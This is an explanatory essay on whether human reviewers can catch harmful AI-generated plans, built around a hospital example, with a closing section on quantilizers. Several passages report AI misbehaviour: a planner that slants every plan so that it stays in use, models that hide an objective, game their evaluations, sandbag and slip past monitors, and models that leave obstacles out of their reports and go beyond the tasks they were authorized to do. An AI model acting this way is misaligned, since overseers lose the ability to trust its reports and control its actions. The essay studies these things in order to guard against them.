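A planner with its own goals can do things that neither kind of search would do by itself. Suppose the hospital's generator has the goal of staying in use. It could add a step to every plan on the list that makes the hospital depend on it, such as a monthly forecast that only it can produce. The ten plans might differ in every other respect, and the director might have a real choice between single rooms and better cleaning. But in the risk formula, the share of the plans she reads that are harmful would be 1, so any plan she accepts would be harmful, however good she is at reviewing. Her only protection is to reject all ten. If she has a 90% chance of catching the harm in each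 plan, independently of the others, she still has a 65% chance of missing it in at least one.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can discover a goal like this. The researchers taught a language model about errors in the scoring systems that developers use in training, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that its training had never rewarded, which suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores and not just a few habits.

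Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three found the hidden objective. Between them, they examined the model's training data and internal workings and tried prompts designed to expose the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

The director is in roughly that position when she questions a plan generator, so the result is discouraging for her, though encouraging for a health authority that can hire auditors and give them full access. But the study involved only one model, with a goal that researchers had deliberately given it, and one team's failure doesn't establish how often questioning fails. The teams were also looking for a problem, which a busy director may have no reason to do.

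A planner with goals can also propose different plans depending on how people will check them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "metagaming" for when a model reasons about how people will grade, reward or monitor it instead of only about the task. It uses "oversight gaming" for when the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean.

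This would make a test of the generator misleading. Suppose it slants 30% of its lists in ordinary use, detects 90% of tests, and slants nothing when it detects one. The authority would then measure a rate of 3%, and running more tests would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 30%.

OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors while carrying out sabotage that OpenAI had requested. These results are evidence that Astra can evade monitoring, but they don't show that it has goals that would lead it to do so unasked.

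### What recent models leave out of their reports

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks people had authorized without checking with them.

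According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the same model had improved in another way, becoming less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it is still hard to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope.

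OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, includes a section on "blocker deception". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing evaluations, and in some tests it was better at evading people who monitor its written reasoning.

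A reviewer who looks only for harmful steps can miss the harm caused by an omitted obstacle. A plan might assign a single room to every patient with resistant bacteria and leave out that the rooms are already full. Each step is harmless, and the director approves the plan. The harm comes when patients have to wait in corridors because no single room is free.

It isn't clear which source these failures come from. Training that rewards finished tasks could produce a model that persists, skips asking for permission and writes a report that sounds complete, even if it has no goal beyond the task. A model with its own goals might do the same. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the root cause and use further training to reward the correct behaviour. The results will depend largely on how OpenAI judges what is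 correct. Training should make the model's reports more honest if graders compare them with a log of its actions, but could favour omissions that graders miss if they judge only how honest the reports sound.

### What the director can do

The obvious ways for the director to use her position are to choose among the plans, ask for more, ask questions about them, or compare them with plans from other generators.

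| What the director does | Pure search | Search for her approval | Planner with its own goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses among options | Removes the harms she can recognize | Removes few harms, because the list favours those she misses | Can't remove a harm that every option shares |
| Asks for more options | Helps if she adds what the score left out | Can improve the concealment if her rejections train the generator | Gets more options with the same slant |
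| Asks questions | Learns what the forecast contains | Gets reassurance if approval also scores the answers | Gets answers that may serve the planner's goals |
| Compares independent generators | Finds errors in a forecast, but not a gap in a shared score | Finds hidden harms if the other generators don't rank by her approval | Finds a slant if the other generators don't share the goals |

A pure search may need several rounds to produce a usable option. When Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, he first scored them on how high their centre of gravity got, and some scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then scored them on how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. Some creatures grew a long pole, kicked the foot of the pole into the air and fell head first, which improved their score nearly tenfold without a jump. GenProg's users eventually got properly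 repaired programs by closing one loophole after another, but they could see each failure on a computer before it mattered. A hospital that discovers a loophole by carrying out the plan can't undo the results by running the search again.

When a search optimizes for the director's approval, it matters whether her rejections are used to train the generator. If she rejects the readiness score and the generator learns from this, it may learn that she dislikes turning patients away, or only that she notices the word "readiness". She can avoid teaching it to hide things by keeping her decisions out of its training, but then she will see the same faults again. She could put her questions to a separate system that forecasts effects and gets no reward for pleasing her.

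Comparing generators works best when they differ in the part that has gone wrong. A second simulator without the memory error would have exposed the flaw in Feldt's brakes, and a second chip would have exposed the one in Thompson's circuit. Two generators that use the same score could both propose turning away the sick. Generators might also agree because a solution is easy to find. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved robots to drive towards a light, and many got there by spinning. A very large share of the possible settings produced spinning, while the textbook way of steering needed a delicate balance. So agreement between separate searches doesn't show that a plan is safe.

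When a planner has its own goals, a second generator can help because it might propose the plan the first one left out. If each independently slants 10% of its lists, both lists will be slanted only 1% of the time. If the generators are two copies of one model, both lists could be slanted 10% of the time, and the director would take their agreement as confirmation.

The person choosing among the plans probably won't know whether they come from pure search or from a planner with its own goals. Auditors could compare the share of harms she catches in random drafts with the share she catches in the plans that reach her. If she catches 90% in the drafts and 20% in the plans that reach her, something is selecting for harms she misses. Auditors could not tell from this test whether the score or the planner is responsible.

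### Whether strong search produces planners with goals

The worry is that developers will end up with a generator that has the goal of staying in use, even though no health authority would ask for one. This could happen because training is itself a search, and the neural network settings that do best on hard tasks might be ones that give the system goals.

Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, argue that an AI system able to complete a large scientific project, such as curing cancer, must behave much as if it picks its actions for the sake of the outcome. They call such a system "approximately consequentialist". Their first reason is that people can give exact instructions for baking a cake, but they can specify a cancer cure only by its outcome because they don't know the steps. Their second is that the system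 will have to get past many obstacles that nobody predicted and that don't resemble earlier ones.

That doesn't yet give the system goals of its own. It could pursue a cancer cure in this sense while working on one and have no goals once it finishes. Barnett and Gillen therefore need the further claim that training a system by its behaviour specifies its goals so imprecisely that it will probably end up with one its developers didn't intend. They base this claim partly on a counting argument like the one Belrose and Pope criticized. Barnett and Gillen say some sections of their report probably contain mistakes, possibly ones that would dramatically change their conclusions. They also accept that AI systems can safely do simpler useful work, such as writing fairly simple code.

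Yudkowsky thinks that training an AI to solve hard problems will also teach it to pursue outcomes in the world, because the two abilities have so much in common. He has compared separating them to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

In the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Ngo gave the opposing answer. He agreed that a highly agentic system would do a task better, but argued that if a much less agentic one can do it very well, selecting for very good performance needn't produce a highly agentic one. He was asking about the first AI able to do a task, not the best one possible. Humans took over the world before solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, because evolution had shaped them for building civilizations rather than for mathematics, and he suggested that an AI could have the opposite strengths.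 In November 2026, Mowshowitz mentioned a claimed computer-checked proof of the hypothesis, obtained with Anthropic's Claude. If it holds up, AI will have proved the hypothesis without first taking over the world, as Ngo hoped, though mathematics is unusually isolated from the rest of the world.

Another commenter doubted that this would extend to running a company that has to sell a real product against strong competition, because a system that can work out how to outwit its competitors is close to realizing that it could outwit people in general. The commenter added that such a system might still be too weak to succeed. Ngo conceded that his reasoning stops being useful at some point, because a general enough system could take over the world even if it were better at other things.

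*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* includes a case that helps illustrate the disagreement. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that learn during their lifetime which objects are poisonous. The networks got high scores with almost no internal connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could score perfectly by eating every other object. This strategy stopped working once the researchers randomized the order.

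Ngo's side can point out that the network got a high score without the ability the researchers were looking for. Barnett and Gillen can answer that the shortcut worked only while the task was predictable, and that curing cancer is not a predictable task. But even a network that learns what is poisonous instead of using the shortcut has no goals about the next experiment. The case is therefore better evidence for Barnett and Gillen's claim about what hard tasks require than for their claim about unintended goals.

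If they are right about unpredictable obstacles, the form of the hospital's plan matters. If the generator writes one twelve-step plan, the ward staff deal with the obstacles. If it receives new data every Monday and sends back instructions, it has to deal with them itself for a year. Developers who train it to do this well will be selecting for whatever traits keep a project going.

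## Whether reviewers can find the harm in a plan

The simplest safeguard is to read the plans and refuse the harmful ones, but Raemon doubted that people could tell which were harmful. The hospital's medical director could miss the harm for several reasons. A plan may cause harm through something it makes possible later, so every line looks fine when she reads it. The forecast may show the result she wants while something else happens on the wards. She may also have too little time to examine the plan closely if she has forty others to read that week.

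### The question nobody asked

In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, John Wentworth imagines asking a future language model, GPT-N, to design a cheap fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The generator does everything he hoped for, so he puts the design on the internet, and soon everyone has cheap, clean power. But eventually people work out that the design is easy to turn into a bomb, and from then on anyone with a garage can build a thermonuclear weapon.

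GPT-N would have mentioned the bomb if Wentworth had asked about it, but he didn't think to ask, and nothing in the task gave the model a reason to bring it up. Nobody hid the harm, and none of the building steps is harmful. Rereading the design might not have prompted him to ask.

Something similar could happen in the hospital. The staff need a daily list of patients who carry resistant bacteria so that they can move them into single rooms. Every step is sensible, and infections fall. A year later, insurers get hold of the list and start refusing to cover the people on it. The generator could have predicted this, but the director only asked about infections.

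Wentworth used the scenario to criticize two common safeguards. One limits an AI to actions that people can undo, but nobody can undo publishing a design. The other leaves safety to the user, which works for a table saw because anyone can see how it might hurt them. But a very capable AI is valuable mainly for problems too complicated for people to follow, and the dangers in those problems are usually hard to see.

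One commenter replied that nothing, including a knife, is safe in everyone's hands, so it isn't news that a tool AI can lead to harm. The usual argument for tools is only that they don't search for ways to defeat their users. Wentworth answered with a story about an aircraft, possibly the B-52, that had identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear, side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the landing gear by mistake, until somebody put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. He thinks that when designers leave a danger for users to avoid, every use carries a risk of an accident. If each use has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious oversight, 1,000 uses have a 63% chance of at least one.

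The commenter didn't think the chance would stay the same, because people learn from accidents, and accident rates have probably been falling for centuries. If there were ten serious oversights in the first year and the number halved every year after that, there would never be more than 20 in total. This is a good answer for table saws but a poor one for bombs that anyone can build, because the first oversight would be an irreversible disaster.

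Another commenter's example shows how selection can remove the warning from a plan. Suppose 99% of the people who invented such a generator would see the danger and keep quiet, and 1% would miss it and publish an article. GPT-N predicts text, so if someone gives it the opening words of such an article, it will continue as one of the 1% would. The reviewer then gets a design that doesn't mention a bomb.

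Someone else objected that the scenario is about the spread of a dangerous technology rather than AI with the wrong goals, and that the remedy is to control who can use the model. That seems right, since a human inventor could make the same mistake, but whoever approves the design still has to notice the bomb.

People can notice the harm in a plan. "Could somebody use this as a weapon?" is an ordinary question, and the director could ask the generator a fixed list of such questions about every plan. One commenter wanted the system itself to keep discussing the consequences with the user, and to help only once it was confident that the user understood them. Either method would probably have caught the garage bomb. But a list can't include a kind of danger that nobody has thought of, and both methods depend on the system answering honestly.

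### The diamond on the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explained why it may be hard to train a system to give honest answers. Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI does it. The design has four parts:

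1. A predictor takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next.
2. People look at these forecasts and judge whether they look good.
3. Developers train a model to predict the judgments.
4. The AI searches for the actions whose forecast should get the best judgment, and carries them out.

People can follow some of the action sequences, but many are far too complicated. One of those might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The forecast picture would then look perfect even though the diamond was gone. Having the owner approve every sequence by hand wouldn't help much, because she would be judging the same picture. In the hospital, the recorded infection count has the same role as the camera.

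Christiano and colleagues favour adding independent sensors, such as more cameras, some of them watching the others. But they don't want to rely on these sensors, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might get past them all. They also think something has gone wrong if you need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

Developers would rather question the predictor directly. If a robber is going to make the camera show a diamond by tampering with it, and the predictor correctly forecasts this, the tampering must appear somewhere in its calculations. "Is the diamond still in the room?" is also a plain question about a physical fact. So developers could add a second output to the predictor's network, called the reporter, to answer questions. They would train it on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly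 in hard ones.

Two very different reporters would perform perfectly in this training. A "direct translator" translates what the predictor has inferred into human terms. A "human simulator" outputs what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. They agree in every easy case, so 10,000 easy cases are no better than 100 for telling them apart. They differ when a plan leaves the diamond missing but makes the video show it in place: the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. If people label some of the easy cases wrongly, training will even favour the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

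Christiano and colleagues looked for training cases that would distinguish the two. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to trick an observer, and afterwards reveals what really happened. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of three and uses one. The observer checks for three others, finds nothing and reports that all is well. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong, and training corrects it. But a reporter that checks for all 100 weaknesses would pass and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

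Another proposal gives the operator AI assistants that do research and explain what they learn, so that people understand more of the attacks. This narrows the gap but may not close it. It may be easier for the predictor to learn a fact through training than for people and their assistants to learn it through research, in which case the predictor will use facts that nobody has explained.

In this worst-case analysis, Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, and they consider it unclear which of the two reporters ordinary training would produce. So the SmartVault shows that a long record of correct answers to easy questions is weak evidence that a system will answer hard ones correctly, but not that systems will usually mislead people who question them.

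The medical director can at least send somebody to the wards to count sick patients, whatever the records show. But she can't check a plan's effects this way before she approves it, because nothing has changed on the wards yet. A trial on two wards would give her some effects to inspect.

### Using one AI to look inside another

In their November 2021 exchange, Shah and Yudkowsky discussed a more direct way to find out what a system has learned. Yudkowsky wanted a concrete example of how an AI too narrow to be dangerous could help make other AIs safe. Shah suggested assistants that would examine the parts of a neural network, run experiments on them and give each one a name that people understand. An assistant might then rewrite the whole network as readable code, or search for inputs that would make it do something people consider bad. Shah thought an AI could become very good at connecting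 a network's activity to human concepts without being generally intelligent or pursuing outcomes in the world.

These tools would explain the system that writes the plans, not the plans themselves. They could still help a reviewer. For example, they could reveal that the generator chose its "ward readiness score" because it predicted that she would approve it.

Yudkowsky guessed that about 5% of such ideas work, so testing 60 similar ideas of his own might turn up three that did. His main objection was that better transparency would only give people "stronger evidence that our systems are planning to kill us" and no way to stop them. Shah answered that the search for bad inputs offers a way, because developers can train the system on whatever it finds. Yudkowsky later said that easy fixes of this sort remove the visible warning signs but leave the underlying problem.

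Yudkowsky's objection has less force when a person chooses the plans. A hospital director who learns that a plan is harmful can refuse it without repairing the generator, and for a hospital that is enough. But Yudkowsky was thinking of systems powerful enough to destroy the world, and he expected that if one developer held back, another would soon build the same thing and go ahead. A reviewer can refuse only the plans that reach her, so her refusal wouldn't protect people from the other developer's plans.

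### Answers trained to win approval

Several experiments have measured how well people judge an AI's work. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the case where training rewards approval. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model until its outputs get high predicted ratings.

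In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write their own tests and run the program. For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions and compared the model's outputs before and after RLHF. Reviewers didn't know which version they were judging.

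For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained with two scores. One came from people's ratings of answers to this kind of question, and the other from general ratings that users of a public website had given to chatbots.

| Task | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings for this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
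| Reading, general ratings | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Reviewers approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more of the outputs after the model's training, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. In the top row, reviewers were wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two options, which is worse than random guessing. The students spent slightly longer on each program after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain their errors.

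The trained models' wrong answers were harder to spot. On the reading task, the models argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics. Their faulty programs were less readable, so the students had to rely on tests instead of following the logic, and some programs passed all the tests a student wrote. The score used in training helps explain this. People in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for programs that passed the two simplest tests available. When they trained models on actual correctness instead, the models got better at the task and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

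These figures give some idea of which row of the earlier table on the director's catch rate is realistic. The students caught about 70% of the wrong programs before the model's training and 52% after. Suppose the director caught the same shares of harmful plans, on lists where half the plans are harmful, and accepted 90% of the sound ones in both cases. The chance that an accepted plan is harmful would then rise from 25% to 35%.

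But the main claim is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs, which they say made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They acknowledge having only partial evidence that the corrections overturn the findings, but they think the bugs alone are enough to threaten the conclusions.

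If they are right, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. But it may still be informative about reviewers, who accepted more of the wrong outputs when the models had exploited a faulty score, even though they tried just as hard as before. Any generator that ranks plans by predicted approval poses the same danger, however it came to do so.

### Help from critics and debates

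Reviewers can get help from AI. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which people found more flaws in summaries and code when a model wrote a critique for them. The models also invented problems. An invented problem can lead the medical director to reject a sound plan, and checking it takes time. Larger models write better critiques, but their own work is also harder to criticize, so reviewers don't necessarily benefit when the model that writes the plan and the model that critiques it both improve.

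In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Each system is meant to expose the other's mistakes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already have firm beliefs. With the help of debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time. Language models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. This is a good reason to give the director an AI judge as a second opinion. Replacing her with one would improve accuracy on such claims but remove the human choice.

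*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used a design meant to rule out human judges who already knew the answers. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a gain that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.028). On related subtopics, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper presents this as a benefit that carries over, but the p-value was 1.0, so the result gives no statistical support for a real gain.

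If debate raised the share of harmful plans the director catches by 16 points, from 70% to 86%, and she still accepted 90% of sound plans, the chance that an accepted plan is harmful would fall from 25% to 13%. This assumes that debate would help her spot harmful plans as much as it helped judges answer questions, which none of these studies tested. The judges were still wrong about four times in ten after a debate.

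*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports a less encouraging result. In two studies, structured assistance gave human judges no overall advantage over consulting a strong model, even in the second study, which recruited more committed participants and let them search the internet freely. The paper notes that in earlier experiments where debate did better than consulting one AI, that AI had argued for the correct answer only half the time. There is much less room to improve on a strong model that tries to be right.

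Both results can be true, and which one applies to the hospital depends on its generator. If half the plans on the list are harmful and the generator produces arguments for all of them, it resembles the adviser that is wrong half the time, and an opponent should help a lot. If the generator mostly proposes sound plans and discloses their weaknesses, the director may do just as well by questioning it without an opponent. She probably won't know which kind of generator she has, which is a reason to use an opponent anyway.

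Help may also become less effective as the generator improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one, including debate and finding hidden faults in code. For a given gap in skill, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but it succeeded less often in every game as the overseen system got stronger.

### When there is too much to read

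In experiments, researchers pay reviewers to judge one thing. Software companies show what happens when AI proposals arrive all day. AI now writes many pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Another person usually reviews a pull request before the company merges it into the product. As with the hospital's plans, the reviewer can accept it, reject it or ask for changes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company first reached that goal in the tenth month, when merged pull requests per engineer were 2.31 times their earlier level. By then, it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written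 by AI.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received a review with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about 50%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment.

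The director's review would prevent much less harm if some plans went ahead without it. Suppose half of all plans are harmful, and she catches 90% of the harmful plans she reviews and accepts 90% of the sound ones. If she reviews every plan, 10% of those that go ahead are harmful. If 32% of plans go ahead without her seeing them, that share rises to 29%, although she is as good a reviewer as before.

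The company's software didn't visibly get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. The AI reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer looked for, or the harm may take longer to appear. The study also covers only one company, which is unusually committed to AI.

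The main problem was the volume of code to review, but reviewers didn't seem to scrutinize code less when AI wrote it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same person in the same month, those written by AI were just as likely to get a human review. They drew about 9% more comments, and reviewers took about 20% longer over them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code, although He and colleagues found no difference in rounds.

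Public software projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organizations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared once the analysis weighted for who had contributed them. The projects reviewed the smallest share of work from people the paper calls "fleet operators", who had automated the most. Their rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, to below 30%.

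*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them, though someone may have read those without commenting. AI agents wrote 72% of the comments that were left. A plan that has comments on its public record may therefore have been discussed only by AI agents.

### From a ten-minute test to a year-long plan

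In most of these experiments, somebody knew the right answer. The reading questions had a correct option, the programs passed or failed a set of tests, and a company can reverse a bad software change within days. The medical director has no answer key when she chooses a plan for a whole year. Wen's reviewers judged one answer or one short program at a time, but she has to judge how dozens of steps will work together, and the harm may come only from the combination. She also has advantages they lacked, because she knows hospitals, can take a month and can consult the people who will carry out the plan. We therefore can't infer her error rate from the rates in these experiments, or even say whether hers would be higher or lower.

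The kind of harm probably matters more than the exact rate. If she has time to read the plan, she should catch most harms that it states in words she understands, such as turning away the sickest patients. A critic can help her find these by pointing to the line. She will tend to miss harms that the plan doesn't state, such as the insurers' use of the patient list, unless someone asks what the plan makes possible. A debate could help a good deal with these, because an opponent has a reason to raise questions that nobody asked the generator.

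Reviewers can't find a harm by reading more carefully if it shows up in neither the plan nor the forecast, as with the missing diamond. An assistant can help only if it has the predictor's information and reports it honestly, and Christiano and colleagues found no training method that guarantees this. None of the studies of critics and debates tested whether those methods reveal this kind of harm in a long plan.

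A health authority could test its reviewers by slipping plans with known harms in among the real ones, and withdrawing any they approve. If the director caught 80 out of 100, her true catch rate for harms of that kind would probably be between 71% and 87%. The authority should run the test in a normal working week, since a director who has set aside her other work for it will do better than usual. The test covers only the harms that somebody at the authority was able to think of, and having an operator try to trick an observer in the SmartVault has the same weakness.

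## Keeping proposals close to plans people would write

A health authority can also guard against harms that nobody thought of by limiting how far the generator searches beyond ordinary plans. Experienced hospital staff rarely write a plan that does serious harm, so a generator that stays close to what they would write should rarely propose one. The amount of protection depends on what "close" means.

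### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, gave a precise answer in a 2016 paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarized before it appeared. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution, meaning the plans people would ordinarily write and how often they would write each one. It then does three things:

1. It ranks the plans by score.
2. Starting from the top, it keeps plans until they make up a chosen fraction q of the base distribution.
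3. It picks one of the kept plans at random, in proportion to how often people would write it.

A quantilizer ranks the plans people might write and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. At q = 100%, it imitates people. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a search for the single best plan. Developers can approximate a 1% quantilizer by drawing 1,000 such plans, keeping the ten best and picking one of those at random.

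Let γ(x) be the chance that people would write plan x, and Q(x) the chance that the quantilizer outputs it. Let c(x) be any cost that is never negative, such as the number of patients a plan harms. Taylor proved that

average of c under Q ≤ (1/q) × average of c under γ.

The proof is short. The kept plans have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to bring the total back to 1. A plan that straddles the cutoff gets less, and all other plans get zero. So Q(x) ≤ γ(x)/q for every plan. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all plans gives the theorem.

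The proof doesn't depend on the score, so the limit holds even if the score is badly wrong. No one has to know which plans are harmful. The authority only needs to know that people's plans do little harm on average.

Taylor also showed that no other method with this guarantee gets a higher average score. If a method made some plan more than 1/q times as likely as people would, and all the cost lay in that plan, the average cost would exceed the limit. So any method that keeps to the limit for every possible cost must keep each plan's probability at or below γ(x)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest average score under that ceiling by giving the best plan as much probability as the ceiling allows, then the next best, and so on until the total reaches 1.

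This claim applies when an authority doesn't know which plans are harmful. If it knew, it could remove those plans and search the rest as hard as it liked.

### The hospital's top 10,000

Suppose the million hospital drafts are plans that experienced staff might write, all equally likely, and that 1,000 of them (0.1%) are harmful. With q = 1%, the generator picks at random from the best 10,000. At worst, all 1,000 harmful plans are among those, so the risk is at most 100 × 0.1% = 10%, compared with 50% when the generator showed the ten best.

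If the medical director catches 90% of harmful plans and accepts 90% of sound ones, the risk of an accepted plan is at most

0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.01 / 0.82 = 1.2%.

Neither safeguard would get there alone. Her review of the top ten left a risk of 10%, and so does the quantilizer without her.

A smaller q gives plans with better forecast results but a weaker guarantee. In the table below, I assume that the forecast reductions in infections follow a bell curve centered on 30%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

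| q | Plans kept | Average forecast fall | Highest possible risk | Highest risk after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 30% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 39% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 43% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 47% | 100% | 100% |

The ten best plans would have an average forecast of about 52%, though the real gains from selection would be smaller throughout because of the optimizer's curse. In the bottom row, the theorem gives no guarantee because there are enough harmful plans to fill the whole list.

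The theorem also covers harms that the director would miss. She would miss 100 of the 1,000 harmful plans, so 0.01% of the plans people write are harmful ones she would miss. With a 1% quantilizer, the chance of getting such a plan is at most 1%, even if it ranks plans by her predicted approval. When the generator showed the ten plans with the highest predicted approval, half of them were harmful ones she would miss. I think the strongest reason to combine a quantilizer with a human reviewer is that the quantilizer limits the kind of selection that makes the review fail.

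Quantilizing also makes it less likely that a plan will delegate the work to a more dangerous system. Arbital's *Mild optimization* discusses a system that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of painting one car pink. That system might build a second AI that maximizes the chance of a pink car, because doing so easily meets the threshold. A quantilizer would rarely do this if people would rarely do it. Suppose one staff plan in 100,000 consists of obeying an AI's instructions every Monday. A 1% quantilizer would propose that plan at most one time in 1,000.

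### Three games with faulty scores

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three games in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finish line, but the score rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated robot has to move forward without falling, but the score rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring part of 901 recorded human attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball.

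Ordinary training to maximize the score exploited the flaw in every game. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned over and fell, and the ball stayed trapped. The quantilizers did better in all three games, but one clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only in Hopper, with q = 1%. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. So the tests are better evidence for staying close to what people do than for picking the top fraction of it.

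Carey also stated the guarantee in a form that helps with choosing q. If people's plans contain an average hidden loss of k, a quantilizer's true result is on average at least its average score minus k/q. If the hidden loss in ordinary hospital plans is 0.1 points of infection reduction, the guarantee in the table is about 38 points at q = 10%, 33 at q = 1%, and below zero at q = 0.1%. With a hidden loss ten times smaller, q = 1% would have the highest guarantee of the four. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey added that if the score hardly distinguishes between plans, imitation is best, because selection adds risk and gains nothing.

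### The best of n drafts

Developers of language models often use a simpler method, best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers, a second model scores them, and the system outputs the highest-scoring answer. The base distribution is the distribution of answers the model would write without selection.

Best-of-n can choose a plan only if the model writes it in at least one of n drafts, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance in a single draft. So best-of-n makes no plan more than n times as likely, and the average harm, however it is measured, is at most n times the average for a single draft. With n = 100, these limits are the same as for a 1% quantilizer. In the hospital example, the chance that 100 random drafts include any harmful plan is 9.5%, so the chance that best-of-100 chooses one is at most 9.5%.

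Researchers usually measure distance from the base with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a generator that outputs plan x with probability π(x), it is

KL = sum over x of π(x) × log(π(x)/γ(x)).

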